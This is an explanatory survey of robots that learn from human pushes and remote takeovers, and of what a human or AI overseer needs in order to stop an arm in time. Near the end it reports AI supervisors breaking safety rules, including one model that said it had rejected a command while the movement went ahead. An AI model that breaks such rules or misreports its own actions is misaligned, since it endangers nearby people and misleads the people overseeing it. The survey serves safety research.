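An ordinary compliant robot gives way when someone pushes it, then returns to its planned path. If it was carrying a cup too high, it goes back to doing so. Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed in 2017 that the robot should instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea further.

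Their robot scores each possible path by a few features, such as its distance from the table and the tilt of the cup. A list of weights, θ, sets how much each feature matters, and the robot follows the path with the highest weighted score. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person intended. It then updates the weights:

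θ ← θ + α(Φ(intended path) − Φ(planned path))

Φ stands for a path's feature values, and α sets the size of the update. The robot immediately replans the rest of the task with the new weights.

For example, a worker might push the bracket arm down because it is travelling too high. If α is 0.5, a push that raises the feature for closeness to the bench by 0.4 and the feature for tilt by 0.1 increases their weights by 0.20 and 0.05. The arm then travels lower, as the worker wanted, but it also tilts the bracket slightly more.

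In the first user study, ten people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup wrongly in three tasks. They used less force and spent less time correcting the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it only gave way to them. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the robot that only gave way. But they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that a hard push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode". Such a change is a concern when the person's hands are still on the arm.

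#### Bumps and other unintended lessons

People rarely change only one thing when they push an arm with seven joints. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the weight for the feature that changed most. In the bracket example, the weight for closeness to the bench would still rise by 0.20, but the weight for tilt would stay the same.

Twelve people tested both versions. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and when two features needed correcting, the robot ended up with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed, and the final height was less accurate than with the original rule. The force people used and the time they spent correcting the robot didn't differ significantly between the versions.

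Neither version handles accidental bumps, because both assume that contact is intentional. If a cleaner's elbow knocks the arm down, a compliant robot springs back, but a learning robot may travel lower for the rest of the task. Updating only the feature that changed most doesn't prevent this, because any bump changes some feature more than the others. A worse case is a sleeve caught on the gripper. The worker pulls away, dragging the gripper along, and the robot could learn to work closer to the worker.

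A designer could let the robot learn from pushes only while the teacher holds an enabling switch, which would also mark which contacts are meant as lessons. Limits on speed, force and distance should stay outside the learned parameters θ so that no push can change them. Ignoring weak or brief forces might also help, although the robot would still learn from a hard accidental knock.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses when a person corrects the robot as a further clue to the person's goal. *Compliant Residual DAgger* applies residual learning to people's pushes, and improved success rates by more than 50% on book flipping and belt assembly. Those results show that robots can learn efficiently from pushes, but they don't measure how often a robot learns from an accidental push.

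### When the policy changes how the arm feels

A policy can also learn to adjust the admittance settings while someone holds the arm. It might lower the damping when the teacher wants to move the arm a long way and raise it for precise work. According to *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction*, schemes that change only the damping can keep a proof of passivity, but schemes that learn the whole stiffness profile lose that proof.

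The reason is visible in the admittance equation. Multiplying it by v shows how the virtual kinetic energy changes when M is constant:

d/dt(½Mv²) = F·v − D·v²

The first term is the power from the person's push. The second removes energy as long as D stays positive, even if D varies. Changing the stiffness, however, can add energy, because a stretched spring stores more energy when it becomes stiffer.

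As with energy tanks, passivity alone doesn't limit the arm's speed. If a teacher pushes with a constant 25 newtons and the policy lowers the damping D from 100 to 20, the steady speed rises from 0.25 to 1.25 metres per second. With a virtual mass of 4 kilograms, the arm reaches about 0.88 metres per second within 0.2 seconds of the change. All the extra energy comes from the teacher, so the passivity proof still holds. A designer therefore also needs a fixed speed limit and a limit on how quickly the damping can change.

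The survey describes another guarantee, uniform ultimate boundedness, which means that the tracking error stays below a fixed value ε after some time T. This is useful for accuracy but weak protection for someone holding the arm, because it doesn't cover the period before T, when a sudden lurch is most likely. The person may also violate the proof's assumptions about disturbances by tensing up or changing grip.

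### Hand guiding or remote demonstration?

A person can also demonstrate a task from a distance with a joystick, a handheld controller or hand gestures. Vanc and colleagues had eight people teach three tasks by hand guiding, joystick and gestures, then replayed each demonstration.

| Task | Replay success: hand guiding | Replay success: joystick | Time per demonstration: hand guiding | Time per demonstration: joystick |
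|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88.0% | 99.2% | 17 s | 26 s |
| Measuring with a probe | 83.0% | 80.3% | 20 s | 39 s |
| Wrapping a cable | 58.1% | 53.1% | 24 s | 65 s |

Hand guiding was faster on every task, but with so few participants, its small advantage on the two harder tasks could be due to chance. All participants found it the easiest method, though the joystick was the least physically demanding. In a 20-person study by Dall'Alba and Boriero, cited by Johannsmeier and Narang, using a gamepad took longer than hand guiding but produced shorter paths and lower interaction forces.

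Teaching by hand can shorten a lesson but increase the teacher's exposure to the arm. Wrapping a cable by hand takes 24 seconds of continuous contact, while using a joystick takes 65 seconds but lets the teacher stand out of reach. The difference in exposure grows when people correct a robot while it learns. Johannsmeier and Narang's operator needed 34% to 64% fewer interventions with hand guiding than with a desktop controller called a SpaceMouse. But someone who corrects the arm by hand must also stay within reach between interventions, while the policy is exploring. If corrections take up 10% of an hour, the operator spends the other 54 minutes beside an arm that is moving by itself. The reduction in interventions is also uncertain, because it comes from one trained operator who knew which method was in use.

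A teacher who guides the arm by hand can feel contact and the limits of the joints, but a recording of positions doesn't capture how hard the teacher pressed. With a remote controller, the operator may feel nothing, but the recorded command includes how far the operator moved the target position past the surface, which roughly indicates how hard the arm pressed.

Li, Cui and Sadigh compared policies trained on 100 demonstrations from each method. Hand-guided data gave the best results for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but not for pressing a soap dispenser. In a separate study with 12 people, participants needed less practice with hand guiding, but most preferred remote control for collecting a lot of data. Combining a few hand-guided demonstrations with many remote ones raised success with the glass from 70% to 75%. This difference of one trial in 20 is too small to show that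 the mixture works better, but it suggests that a teacher can spend much less time holding the arm without making the policy noticeably worse.

Clean demonstrations can also leave out information that matters for safety. Li, Cui and Sadigh's replay removes the teacher's hands from the images, and Johannsmeier and Narang's operator kept both hands out of view of the wrist cameras. This helps the policy learn the task, but its training images may never have shown a hand near the gripper before the robot starts working beside someone.

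## Human operators who correct a robot while it learns

An operator who corrects a robot by remote control can stay out of its reach, unlike a teacher who holds its arm. Whether remote correction also protects other people depends on how quickly the operator notices danger and what the robot learns from each correction.

### The takeover loop

Suppose the bracket arm is learning to pick brackets out of a box while an operator watches. The policy sends the arm a small motion 10 times a second. When the gripper heads for the rim of the box, the operator pushes a SpaceMouse, and the software carries out the operator's motion instead of the policy's. A second or two later the operator lets go and the policy resumes. The correction is then added to the stored steps that the learner uses to update the policy.

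Luo, Xu and colleagues, who used this loop in HIL-SERL (2024), compare it to HG-DAgger, a method Kelly and colleagues published in 2019. HG-DAgger addresses a weakness of plain imitation. A policy trained only on good demonstrations has no examples of how to recover from a mistake. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, about 63% of 100-step attempts will contain at least one, and each mistake can take the robot further from the situations in its training data. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot, decides when to take over and steers it back on course. The policy then learns to copy those corrections.

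HIL-SERL also lets a person take over the robot, but the policy learns from reward instead of copying the person's actions. It stores each correction in two memories, one for human demonstrations and one for everything that happens during training. The policy's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws equally from both memories, so if the first holds 5,000 steps and the second 30,000, a step from a correction is sampled seven times as often as one of the policy's own.

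Because the reward favours speed, the learner may also undo what an operator teaches. If the operator steers the arm around someone's hand, the learner may later go back to the direct route.

### What HIL-SERL achieved

Luo, Xu and colleagues trained robots to fit parts into a motherboard, assemble a shelf and a car dashboard, pass an object between two arms, flip an object in a pan and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours per task, except for fitting a timing belt onto pulleys, which took 6 hours. Each policy succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Policies that only imitated people succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. For most tasks, these policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using as many attempts and a similar amount of human correction.

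The corrections mattered a great deal on some tasks. When given 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the robot succeeded in 48% of trials with a memory card and in none with the dashboard. It still flipped the object in the pan every time.

Luo, Xu and colleagues tracked the operator's workload by measuring the intervention rate, the share of steps in an attempt that the operator controlled. In the tasks they plotted, their method's rate fell to zero by the end of training, while HG-DAgger's didn't fall consistently. The operator's takeovers were long at first and became shorter. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, because the learner then overestimates how well things are going and training can become unstable.

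An intervention rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the robot has stopped making mistakes, because the operator may have missed some or grown used to them. The 100 successful trials make this unlikely only for mistakes that would have made the task fail.

Operators also can't correct every kind of motion. Luo, Xu and colleagues considered live corrections impractical for the Jenga task, in which the whip moves very fast, and gave the robot 30 demonstrations instead. Operators therefore offer the least protection during fast motions, so these need automatic limits.

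### When a rescue hides the mistake

When an operator steps in just in time, the policy can learn that a dangerous motion leads to success. Suppose the bracket arm swings towards a worker's hand, the operator takes over 5 steps later, and the handover succeeds 20 steps after that. With a discount factor of 0.98, a learner that credits the whole attempt would value the swing at about 0.60. Without the operator, the attempt might have failed and earned no reward. HIL-SERL's step-by-step update reduces this credit but can still give some of it to the swing.

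*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system designed to remove the undeserved credit. PACT uses a model of task progress to find where the robot started losing progress before a takeover. If the learner assigns a higher value to the policy's action at the takeover than to the operator's, PACT lowers the value of the steps leading up to the takeover. Across five tasks on a real arm, PACT's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and the share of steps under human control was 32.3%, compared with 47.1%. Multiplying that share by the run time for each task gives an average of roughly 24 minutes of human control per task with PACT and 40 with HIL-SERL.

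*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that lowers the value of up to 10 policy actions just before each takeover, relative to an action learned from successful human experience. At 10 actions a second, the penalty covers at most the last second, so it misses the original mistake if the operator takes longer than that to respond.

The operator can also mark a situation as unrecoverable, and the learner then gives it the same value as an attempt that never succeeds. This could teach the robot about danger without anyone getting hurt, but it would treat trapping a person's hand as no worse than losing a bracket. To use the marks for human safety, a designer would need to add a much larger penalty.

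ReF-HIL also discourages the policy from choosing actions far from those people have taken. The robot estimates this boundary from data, so it isn't a guaranteed limit like the safety filters described earlier. ReF-HIL reached 90% success on all five of its tasks within 18 to 63 minutes of active training, though on one task, assembling gears, the robot did slightly better without the boundary.

#### Learning from the rejected action

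Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store the operator's action together with the action the policy had proposed. The learner moves the policy towards the first and away from the second, so the policy can learn to avoid an action that the robot never carried out. The strength of this push depends on

σ(Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a_policy))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the operator's detour around a hand would lead to success in 20 steps and the policy's direct route in 10, their values are about 0.67 and 0.82, and the strength is 0.46. If the operator's route were the shorter one, it would be 0.54. The correction therefore keeps much of its influence when it costs time, but it gains nothing from having protected someone.

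OHP-RL succeeded in 100% of trials at pressing a bell, compared with 98% for HIL-SERL, 70% at pushing a ball, compared with 36%, and 68% at moving a sandbag, compared with 16%. Interventions also fell faster during training with OHP-RL.

#### How much does the undeserved credit matter?

*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that it may matter little. Its learner credits whole attempts, including any mistakes before a rescue. The policy copies either a stored action or its own current one, whichever has the higher value. On a real task of picking up and inserting a USB plug, the learner reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about 5 hours to converge.

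This suggests that undeserved credit doesn't have to slow learning much. It doesn't show that the policy stopped making the motions that had required operators to step in, because a robot can make those motions and still succeed. A better test would be to count how often the finished policy returns to the situations in which operators had taken over.

Comparisons with HIL-SERL also depend heavily on the set-up. Luo, Xu and colleagues needed 2.5 hours to train it to pick up and insert a USB plug. Another team needed 6 minutes for an easier version of the task with a fixed starting position. In the ReF-HIL experiments, HIL-SERL succeeded in at most 16.7% of trials on any task. The size of the improvement in any one of these papers therefore does not reliably predict what another laboratory would see.

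### Late rescues and clumsy takeovers

Waiting longer before taking over gives the robot examples of how to recover, but the operator then has to take control when the robot is already in trouble, which is especially hard with a humanoid. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, describes a system with two people. A supervisor watches the robot and pauses its policy when a failure looks likely. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment then copies the robot's posture as closely as possible, and the supervisor hands over control.

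Even skilled operators hesitated at first, pulled a hand back or needed time to adapt. On both tasks, HG-DAgger, which copies everything the operator does, left the robot performing worse than it had before any corrections. ROVE learns which parts of a takeover helped. It places a penalty at the end of the clumsy phase so that the learner doesn't treat that phase as a good recovery. When the researchers moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, success fell from 65% to 50%, but that is a difference of 3 trials in 20 and could easily be chance.

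Over three rounds of practice and correction with ROVE, the robot's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. The robot learned to go back over marks it had missed, which policies trained only on demonstrations rarely did. This supports the idea that late rescues teach a robot to recover, although ROVE updates the policy between rounds rather than continuously.

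An operator can safely wait to correct a robot when the worst outcome is a badly placed slice of bread. But if the robot is about to hit someone's hand, the first peak in contact force may pass before the operator reacts. A designer could stage late corrections with a dummy hand, so the robot still learns from them, and have operators step in early whenever a real person is nearby.

#### Sudden movements at the handover

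The arm can also jerk when the operator takes over. A SpaceMouse sends small movements relative to the gripper's current position, so the arm doesn't have to match the operator's posture. With motion capture, a mismatch between the operator's posture and the arm's can cause a sudden movement. If the operator's hand is 20 centimetres from the matching position, the robot's target jumps by that distance. At a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, the arm would immediately pull with 60 newtons unless another limit applied.

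ROVE reduces this risk by pausing the robot while the operator lines up with it and by smoothing the first commands. Its experiments measured task success, so they don't show how much force or acceleration remains at the handover. Smoothing could slow an operator who is trying to pull the arm away from someone, so an emergency stop should bypass the smoothing.

Another kind of takeover leaves the policy partly in control. *HiL-ResRL* adds the operator's scaled command to the base policy's action instead of replacing it. This reduces the operator's work when the base policy is nearly right. But if the base policy moves the gripper 2 centimetres towards a person's hand at each step and the operator can subtract only 1, the gripper keeps advancing, so the operator needs a separate way to stop the arm.

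### Handing the operator's job to software

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the operator's corrections with rules based on one recorded demonstration. The system, AutoSERL, compares the gripper's position with a section of the recorded path, and this section moves forward along the path over time. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the section, and that point isn't behind it, the software moves the gripper there. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the software returns it to an earlier point and replays part of the demonstration.

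AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials on each of its six tasks. It learned to hang up a spoon in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL, but was slower at learning to insert a USB plug, taking 8 minutes compared with 6. A person still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded.

AutoSERL switches its corrections off once the policy completes an attempt with fewer than 10 of them. When the researchers left them on in a drawer-opening task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Liu, Yu and colleagues partly blame the policy's growing reliance on the corrections. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that constant correction can harm learning, though it comes from one task and from automatic corrections.

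The same rules wouldn't protect a person well. The recorded path avoids obstacles that were there during the demonstration, but not a hand that enters it later. A correction could push the arm into that hand. A protective system also shouldn't turn off just because the robot has become good at its task.

#### An automatic intervener with a human override

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lets software do most of the correcting and keeps a human operator in reserve. The software chooses among the robot's current policy, a controller that steers the robot back to a demonstrated path, and a program written for the task. It learns from task reward, with penalties for using help and for taking a long time. It also periodically runs the policy without help, and does so for longer when the policy performs well.

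Lin and colleagues compared four systems on five tasks with a real arm:

| System | Steps under human control | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene, an earlier version | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

AutoSERL still needed an operator in these tests because one demonstration didn't cover every failure. In one case its gripper closed without catching a ring, and the arm followed the recorded path anyway.

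With UniIntervene++, training a robot to move rings took 131 minutes, or about 82,000 steps. The operator controlled 0.30% of those steps, about 25 seconds in total, but someone had to be ready to take over throughout. The next section discusses how hard it is to stay alert for such rare events.

The human share also understates how much help the robot needed, because it leaves out the software's corrections. Across the five tasks, the software or the operator corrected the robot in 56% of steps. The need for help fell as the policy improved at moving rings, where its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

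Most human takeovers happened early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The software's reward has no term for danger to people, so the software learns to step in when that helps the task. It may also prevent some dangerous motions, but it can't replace an overseer who watches for people.

### What "safe" means in these studies

The six main studies all involve real robots, and most present human or automatic corrections as a way to make exploration safer. The corrections mainly protect the robot, the parts and the progress of the task. None of the six studies reports the operator's distance from the robot or any measured force on a person.

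| System | How the operator took part | Was anyone within reach? | What the safety measures address |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | SpaceMouse | Yes, during some tests and resets | Random actions that could damage the robot or delicate parts |
| OHP-RL | SpaceMouse | Not reported | Unstable contact, stress on hardware and irreversible failures |
| ReF-HIL | SpaceMouse | Not reported | Situations from which the task can't succeed |
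| ROVE | Headset and motion capture, with a separate supervisor | Not reported | Sudden joint movements at takeover |
| UniIntervene++ | SpaceMouse, as an override | Not reported | "Unsafe states", without a definition |
| AutoSERL | Judged success but made no corrections | Not reported | Damage to the robot, collisions with its surroundings and getting stuck |

HIL-SERL shows most clearly that people were near a moving arm. To test the finished policies, people forced grippers open mid-task and disturbed the timing belt while the robots were fitting it. In the cable-clipping task, a person reset the scene by hand. The controller's force limit, described earlier, would have reduced the danger, but the researchers tested whether the robots recovered and did not test how hard they could press on a hand.

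Gentle contact and smooth takeovers help protect both people and hardware, but protecting one can conflict with protecting the other. OHP-RL counts a sideways approach to the bell as unsafe because it could knock the bell over. But if a worker's hand were above the bell, the sideways approach might be safer for the worker.

An experiment by Mo and colleagues suggests that corrections made to protect people can be less useful for teaching the robot. In the sandbag task, operators normally steered the arm back towards a good path. When they instead steered it away from unsafe regions, OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, and the rate for a rival method that copies corrections more closely fell from 66% to 30%. An operator who pulls the arm away from someone's hand makes much the same kind of correction. Operators judged by how quickly the robot learns may be tempted to nudge the arm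 onwards when they should move it back.

Separate controls would reduce this conflict. The operator could use the SpaceMouse to teach and a stop button to protect people, and the learner could treat each stop as a serious failure rather than a demonstration. *HiL-ResRL* has a similar emergency command that marks the attempt as a failure and resets the scene, though its stated purpose is to protect the hardware. If the reset moves the arm automatically, as it does in several HIL-SERL tasks, it could further harm someone whose hand is caught. A stop meant to protect people should prevent any reset until someone has checked that nobody is trapped.

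## How capable the overseer must be

To keep the bracket arm from hurting someone, an overseer, whether a person or an automatic system, has to meet six conditions:

1. The overseer perceives the hazard, such as a hand behind the box of brackets.
2. The overseer recognises it as a hazard.
3. The overseer acts in time.
4. The robot obeys the command.
5. The robot has a safe state to go to.
6. The overseer can keep this up for hours.

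None of these requires being better than the robot at its task. SHaRe-RL's arm learned to insert connectors faster than a human expert, but that expert could still see a finger in front of the socket and press stop. The overseer doesn't need to be stronger than the robot either, as long as the stop button acts directly on the motors or brakes, except when someone has to push the arm off a trapped hand.

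Recognizing danger is the part of the overseer's job that comes closest to requiring skill at the robot's task, because a very capable robot may make useful motions that look odd to the person watching. But the overseer only has to judge whether a motion endangers someone, and can stop the robot when in doubt.

Stepping in and finishing a robot's task is much harder than stopping the robot. In *Body and Soul* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model supervised a robot policy from Xiaomi. It rescued 11 of 29 tasks that the policy alone had failed through bad decisions, and 24 of 50 that it had failed through poor execution. Astra had stepped in on 46 of the 48 tasks that remained unsolved, but the new grasp, the retry or the return of control to the policy went wrong. An overseer who only has to stop the arm doesn't have to do any of these things.

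### How far the arm moves before someone presses stop

If an operator takes half a second to press the stop button, an arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 50 centimetres in that time, and a policy that acts 10 times a second takes five more actions before braking starts. With an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the arm has 2 joules of kinetic energy, about four times the limit for blunt contact with a hand. At 0.25 metres per second, it covers 12.5 centimetres and its energy is about a quarter of the limit.

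Half a second is a realistic average reaction time but a poor basis for a safety margin, because some responses take much longer. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) describes a Japanese experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm and it moved towards them instead. They hit the stop button after 0.53 seconds on average, but a response two standard deviations slower would take 1.42 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.42 metres and takes 14 actions. Some people will be even slower. The standard deviation was nearly as large as the average, and reaction times can't be negative, so there must have been a long tail of slow responses.

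In a pilot test by Helander and colleagues, nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth and pressed a button when it overshot its target. They took about 400 milliseconds to react when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and 250 milliseconds when it moved at 45, probably because fast motion is easier to notice. The faster arm still overshot further, by 10.9 centimetres instead of 6. These reaction times are close to the best possible, because the men had practised, knew which error to expect and saw it in at least one movement in ten.

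Working conditions are usually worse. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) tested nine people and found that the robot arm travelled further before they stopped it if they had a demanding second task, the light was very dim, or the motion began at the edge of their vision. A co-worker busy fitting brackets is likely to have both the second task and the bad viewing angle.

#### The fastest speed a person can police

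Let d be the gap between the gripper and the person when the motion goes wrong, T the total delay before braking, and a the deceleration. The arm travels vT before it brakes and v²/(2a) while braking, so it stops in time if

vT + v²/(2a) ≤ d

The highest safe speed is therefore

v = a(√(T² + 2d/a) − T)

The table uses a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and a machine delay of 0.1 seconds, as in the earlier separation example. It assumes the person at risk stands still.

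| Gap | Operator reacts in 0.53 s | Operator reacts in 1.42 s | Automatic stop, machine delay only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.15 m/s | 0.07 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 20 cm | 0.29 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 0.78 m/s |
| 50 cm | 0.66 m/s | 0.32 m/s | 1.35 m/s |

With a gap of 20 centimetres, a person can stop the arm in time only if it moves slower than about 13 centimetres per second. A Japanese safety association endorsed a similar limit, 14 centimetres per second, for teaching robots. At the more common limit of 25 centimetres per second, the arm travels 39 centimetres before a slow operator can stop it. Helander and colleagues call that limit "clearly arbitrary", and Beauchamp recommends 17 centimetres per second for robots without an enabling switch.

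Above these speeds, an automatic layer has to stop the robot. In *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), a robot stopped in less than 86 milliseconds on average after a camera system reported a person in the danger zone. That figure excludes the time the cameras take to detect someone. The controller held the arm in place with the motors on. The researchers assumed that stopping the robot by cutting the power would take 400 milliseconds.

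During a handover, the gap between the robot and the person shrinks to zero, so nobody can prevent contact however slowly the robot moves, and only the limits on energy and force protect the person. By the time an average operator reaches the stop button, a trapped hand is already in the quasi-static phase of contact. The operator can still free the hand and keep the arm from starting its next attempt.

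### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

The operator in the UniIntervene++ experiment spent almost the whole training run waiting for something to go wrong. People detect less the longer they keep watch, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. It typically sets in within 15 minutes, and in as little as 8 under demanding conditions, according to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

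Most evidence on the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time, comes from laboratories. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found 608 studies of the decrement in a medical database, but only four in real workplaces. In one of the four, radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, while in another, 16 operators showed no decline. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that drivers who monitor automated cars detect fewer critical events over time. Their job is probably the closest to a robot operator's, because they watch a machine that nearly always performs well and must suddenly act when it doesn't.

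*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments that mix a common and a rare target in one session, so that people are equally alert for both. People still tend to miss the rare one more often, so boredom isn't the whole explanation.

Signal detection theory, which Helander and colleagues apply to stop buttons, offers a reason. Every movement looks dangerous to some degree, and the operator presses stop once the impression is strong enough. The best threshold depends on the share p of movements that are really dangerous:

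β = g(1 − p)/p

Here g is the harm from a needless stop divided by the harm from a missed danger. Stopping the robot is worthwhile when a dangerous movement would be at least β times as likely as a safe one to give the operator the same impression. As dangerous movements become rarer, β rises and the operator needs stronger evidence to stop the robot.

The next table applies this to an operator who considers a missed danger 100 times worse than a needless stop. It assumes that dangerous movements look, on average, three standard deviations more alarming than safe ones.

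| Dangerous movements | Share the operator catches | Missed per million movements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | about 1,070 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77% | about 230 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | about 50 |

The better robot is still safer overall, but by less than its error rate suggests. Dangerous movements become 1,000 times rarer, but those the overseer misses become only about 20 times rarer. Helander and colleagues note that people adjust their threshold less than the theory recommends, so detection may drop less than this, although fatigue would make it drop more.

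#### Trust and reluctance to press the button

A worker's trust in a robot affects the same threshold, because someone who has seen thousands of good handovers needs stronger evidence to believe that the next one is going wrong. Social pressure can raise the threshold too. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved with robot arms while a colleague held a red stop button. When one arm began to behave strangely, the colleague pressed the button only after the arm had come close to the dancer's thigh. She said she had worried about shutting the robot down while the dancer was having a great time, and also that she hadn't pressed the button properly.

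*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) explains that detections can fall because the watcher becomes less able to tell targets from non-targets or more reluctant to respond. Short shifts and better lighting may help operators who no longer notice danger, but hesitant operators need a clear rule that nobody will blame them for stopping the robot needlessly.

Staged errors might also help. In one of the four workplace studies, researchers added simulated threats to baggage screeners' X-ray images. A robot company could stage dangerous movements towards a dummy hand. If the staged errors looked real and raised the apparent error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the operator in the table would catch 77% of dangerous movements instead of 49%.

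#### One supervisor, several robots

A supervisor who watches several robots has much less time to react. Suppose the supervisor looks at four arms in turn, for 3 seconds each. When one arm begins a dangerous motion, there is a 75% chance that the supervisor is looking at another, and it then takes 4.5 seconds on average to look back. Even at 0.25 metres per second, the arm travels more than a metre in that time.

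The robots can instead call for help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compares no alerts, alerts at a fixed threshold, and alerts whose timing the software has learned. Twenty people each supervised one four-legged robot as it explored outdoors, and decided after each alert whether to intervene. When one person supervises many robots, requests can queue. If each robot needs 30 seconds of help once an hour, at random times, a request waits on average a little over a second in a group of 10 and about a minute in a group of 96.

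A supervisor who takes a minute to respond can still help a robot that has stopped because it can't find a bracket, but is far too slow to protect a person whose hand is in danger. The supervisor is also alerted only if the robot's software detects the problem. One supervisor can therefore help a large fleet with its tasks, but each robot needs its own automatic safeguards against injuring people.

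### Hot drinks, blades and other hazards that need context

Automatic protection works best against collisions, because a filter can calculate distance, speed and energy. It works less well when the danger comes from what the robot is holding. An arm can hand someone a knife blade-first or tip hot coffee onto them while moving slowly and staying within every energy limit.

Stopping a robot can itself cause harm. When a level cup slows, the surface of the liquid tilts by an angle whose tangent is the deceleration divided by gravity. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared tilts it by 14 degrees, while an abrupt stop at 10 metres per second squared tilts it by about 46 degrees. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated safety tests for robot policies, uses a 15-degree tilt of the held object as a conservative proxy for a spill. The tests would need additional signals to cover real spills,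 heat or people nearby.

#### What current AI models can recognise

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI models understand dangers that are immediately obvious to people, such as a blade pointing toward a worker. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, is based on hospital injury reports and the physical limits of robots. When given a written scene, the leading models of September 2025 picked the most likely type of injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did 27 percentage points worse on video, and GPT-5 did 40 points worse.

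The models also had to find the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. In a third test, the models had to point only at objects that a stated rule allowed the robot to handle, which could mean judging from steam that an object was too hot. They broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

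Newer models are probably better, but the published figures aren't directly comparable. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model finds key moments in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 48 centimetres in that time. It also reports that the model halts a humanoid when a person is near and resumes once the area is clear. The forklift in the Washington State death restarted in the same way, so this feature also needs a person to release the robot before it moves again. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the company's human-detection feature as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures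 whether a model rejects unsafe robot commands and asks for human help when uncertain.

A robot that recognises an object as dangerous doesn't necessarily move more carefully around it. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) placed different obstacles at the same spot in simulated homes and found that current AI policies don't consistently adapt their motion to the type of obstacle. They did better when the model chose speeds and distances separately from writing the task code, which somewhat supports keeping the overseer separate from the policy.

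#### The cost of thinking

The other limit is how quickly the overseer can decide. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Astra and Claude Fable, on steering a simulated robot through city streets. When the simulation paused while the model decided, 19.8% of trips on the hardest setting finished without a safety event. In real time, only 0.7% did, and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip.

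Most of the extra collisions happened while the robot was waiting for a decision, for example when a pedestrian walked into it, and many of those would do little harm. Collisions while the robot was carrying out an action are a fairer measure of the danger of acting on an outdated image, and these rose from 3.3 to 6.4. More reasoning lowered that number to 5.9, but the longer waits pushed total collisions to 62. For Fable, the highest reasoning setting raised the response time from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. The models had no fast safety layer beneath them, so these results show what happens when a slow overseer works alone.

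*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested language models as supervisors of a humanoid robot, using simple written rules such as stopping when a person is within half a metre. In the main tests, the commands and sensor readings were text. Over 500 commands with the full conversation in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times and GPT-4o-mini 19 times. These are small, older models, so stronger ones may do better. In one case, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected a command, but the movement went ahead at 50% speed with a person 0.6 metres away. A stop therefore has to take effect in the motors, whatever the model replies.

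The three cloud models took a median of 3.7 to 5.9 seconds per command. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple programs should enforce numerical limits and that language models should handle rules no sensor can check, such as "do not hand the tool blade-first".

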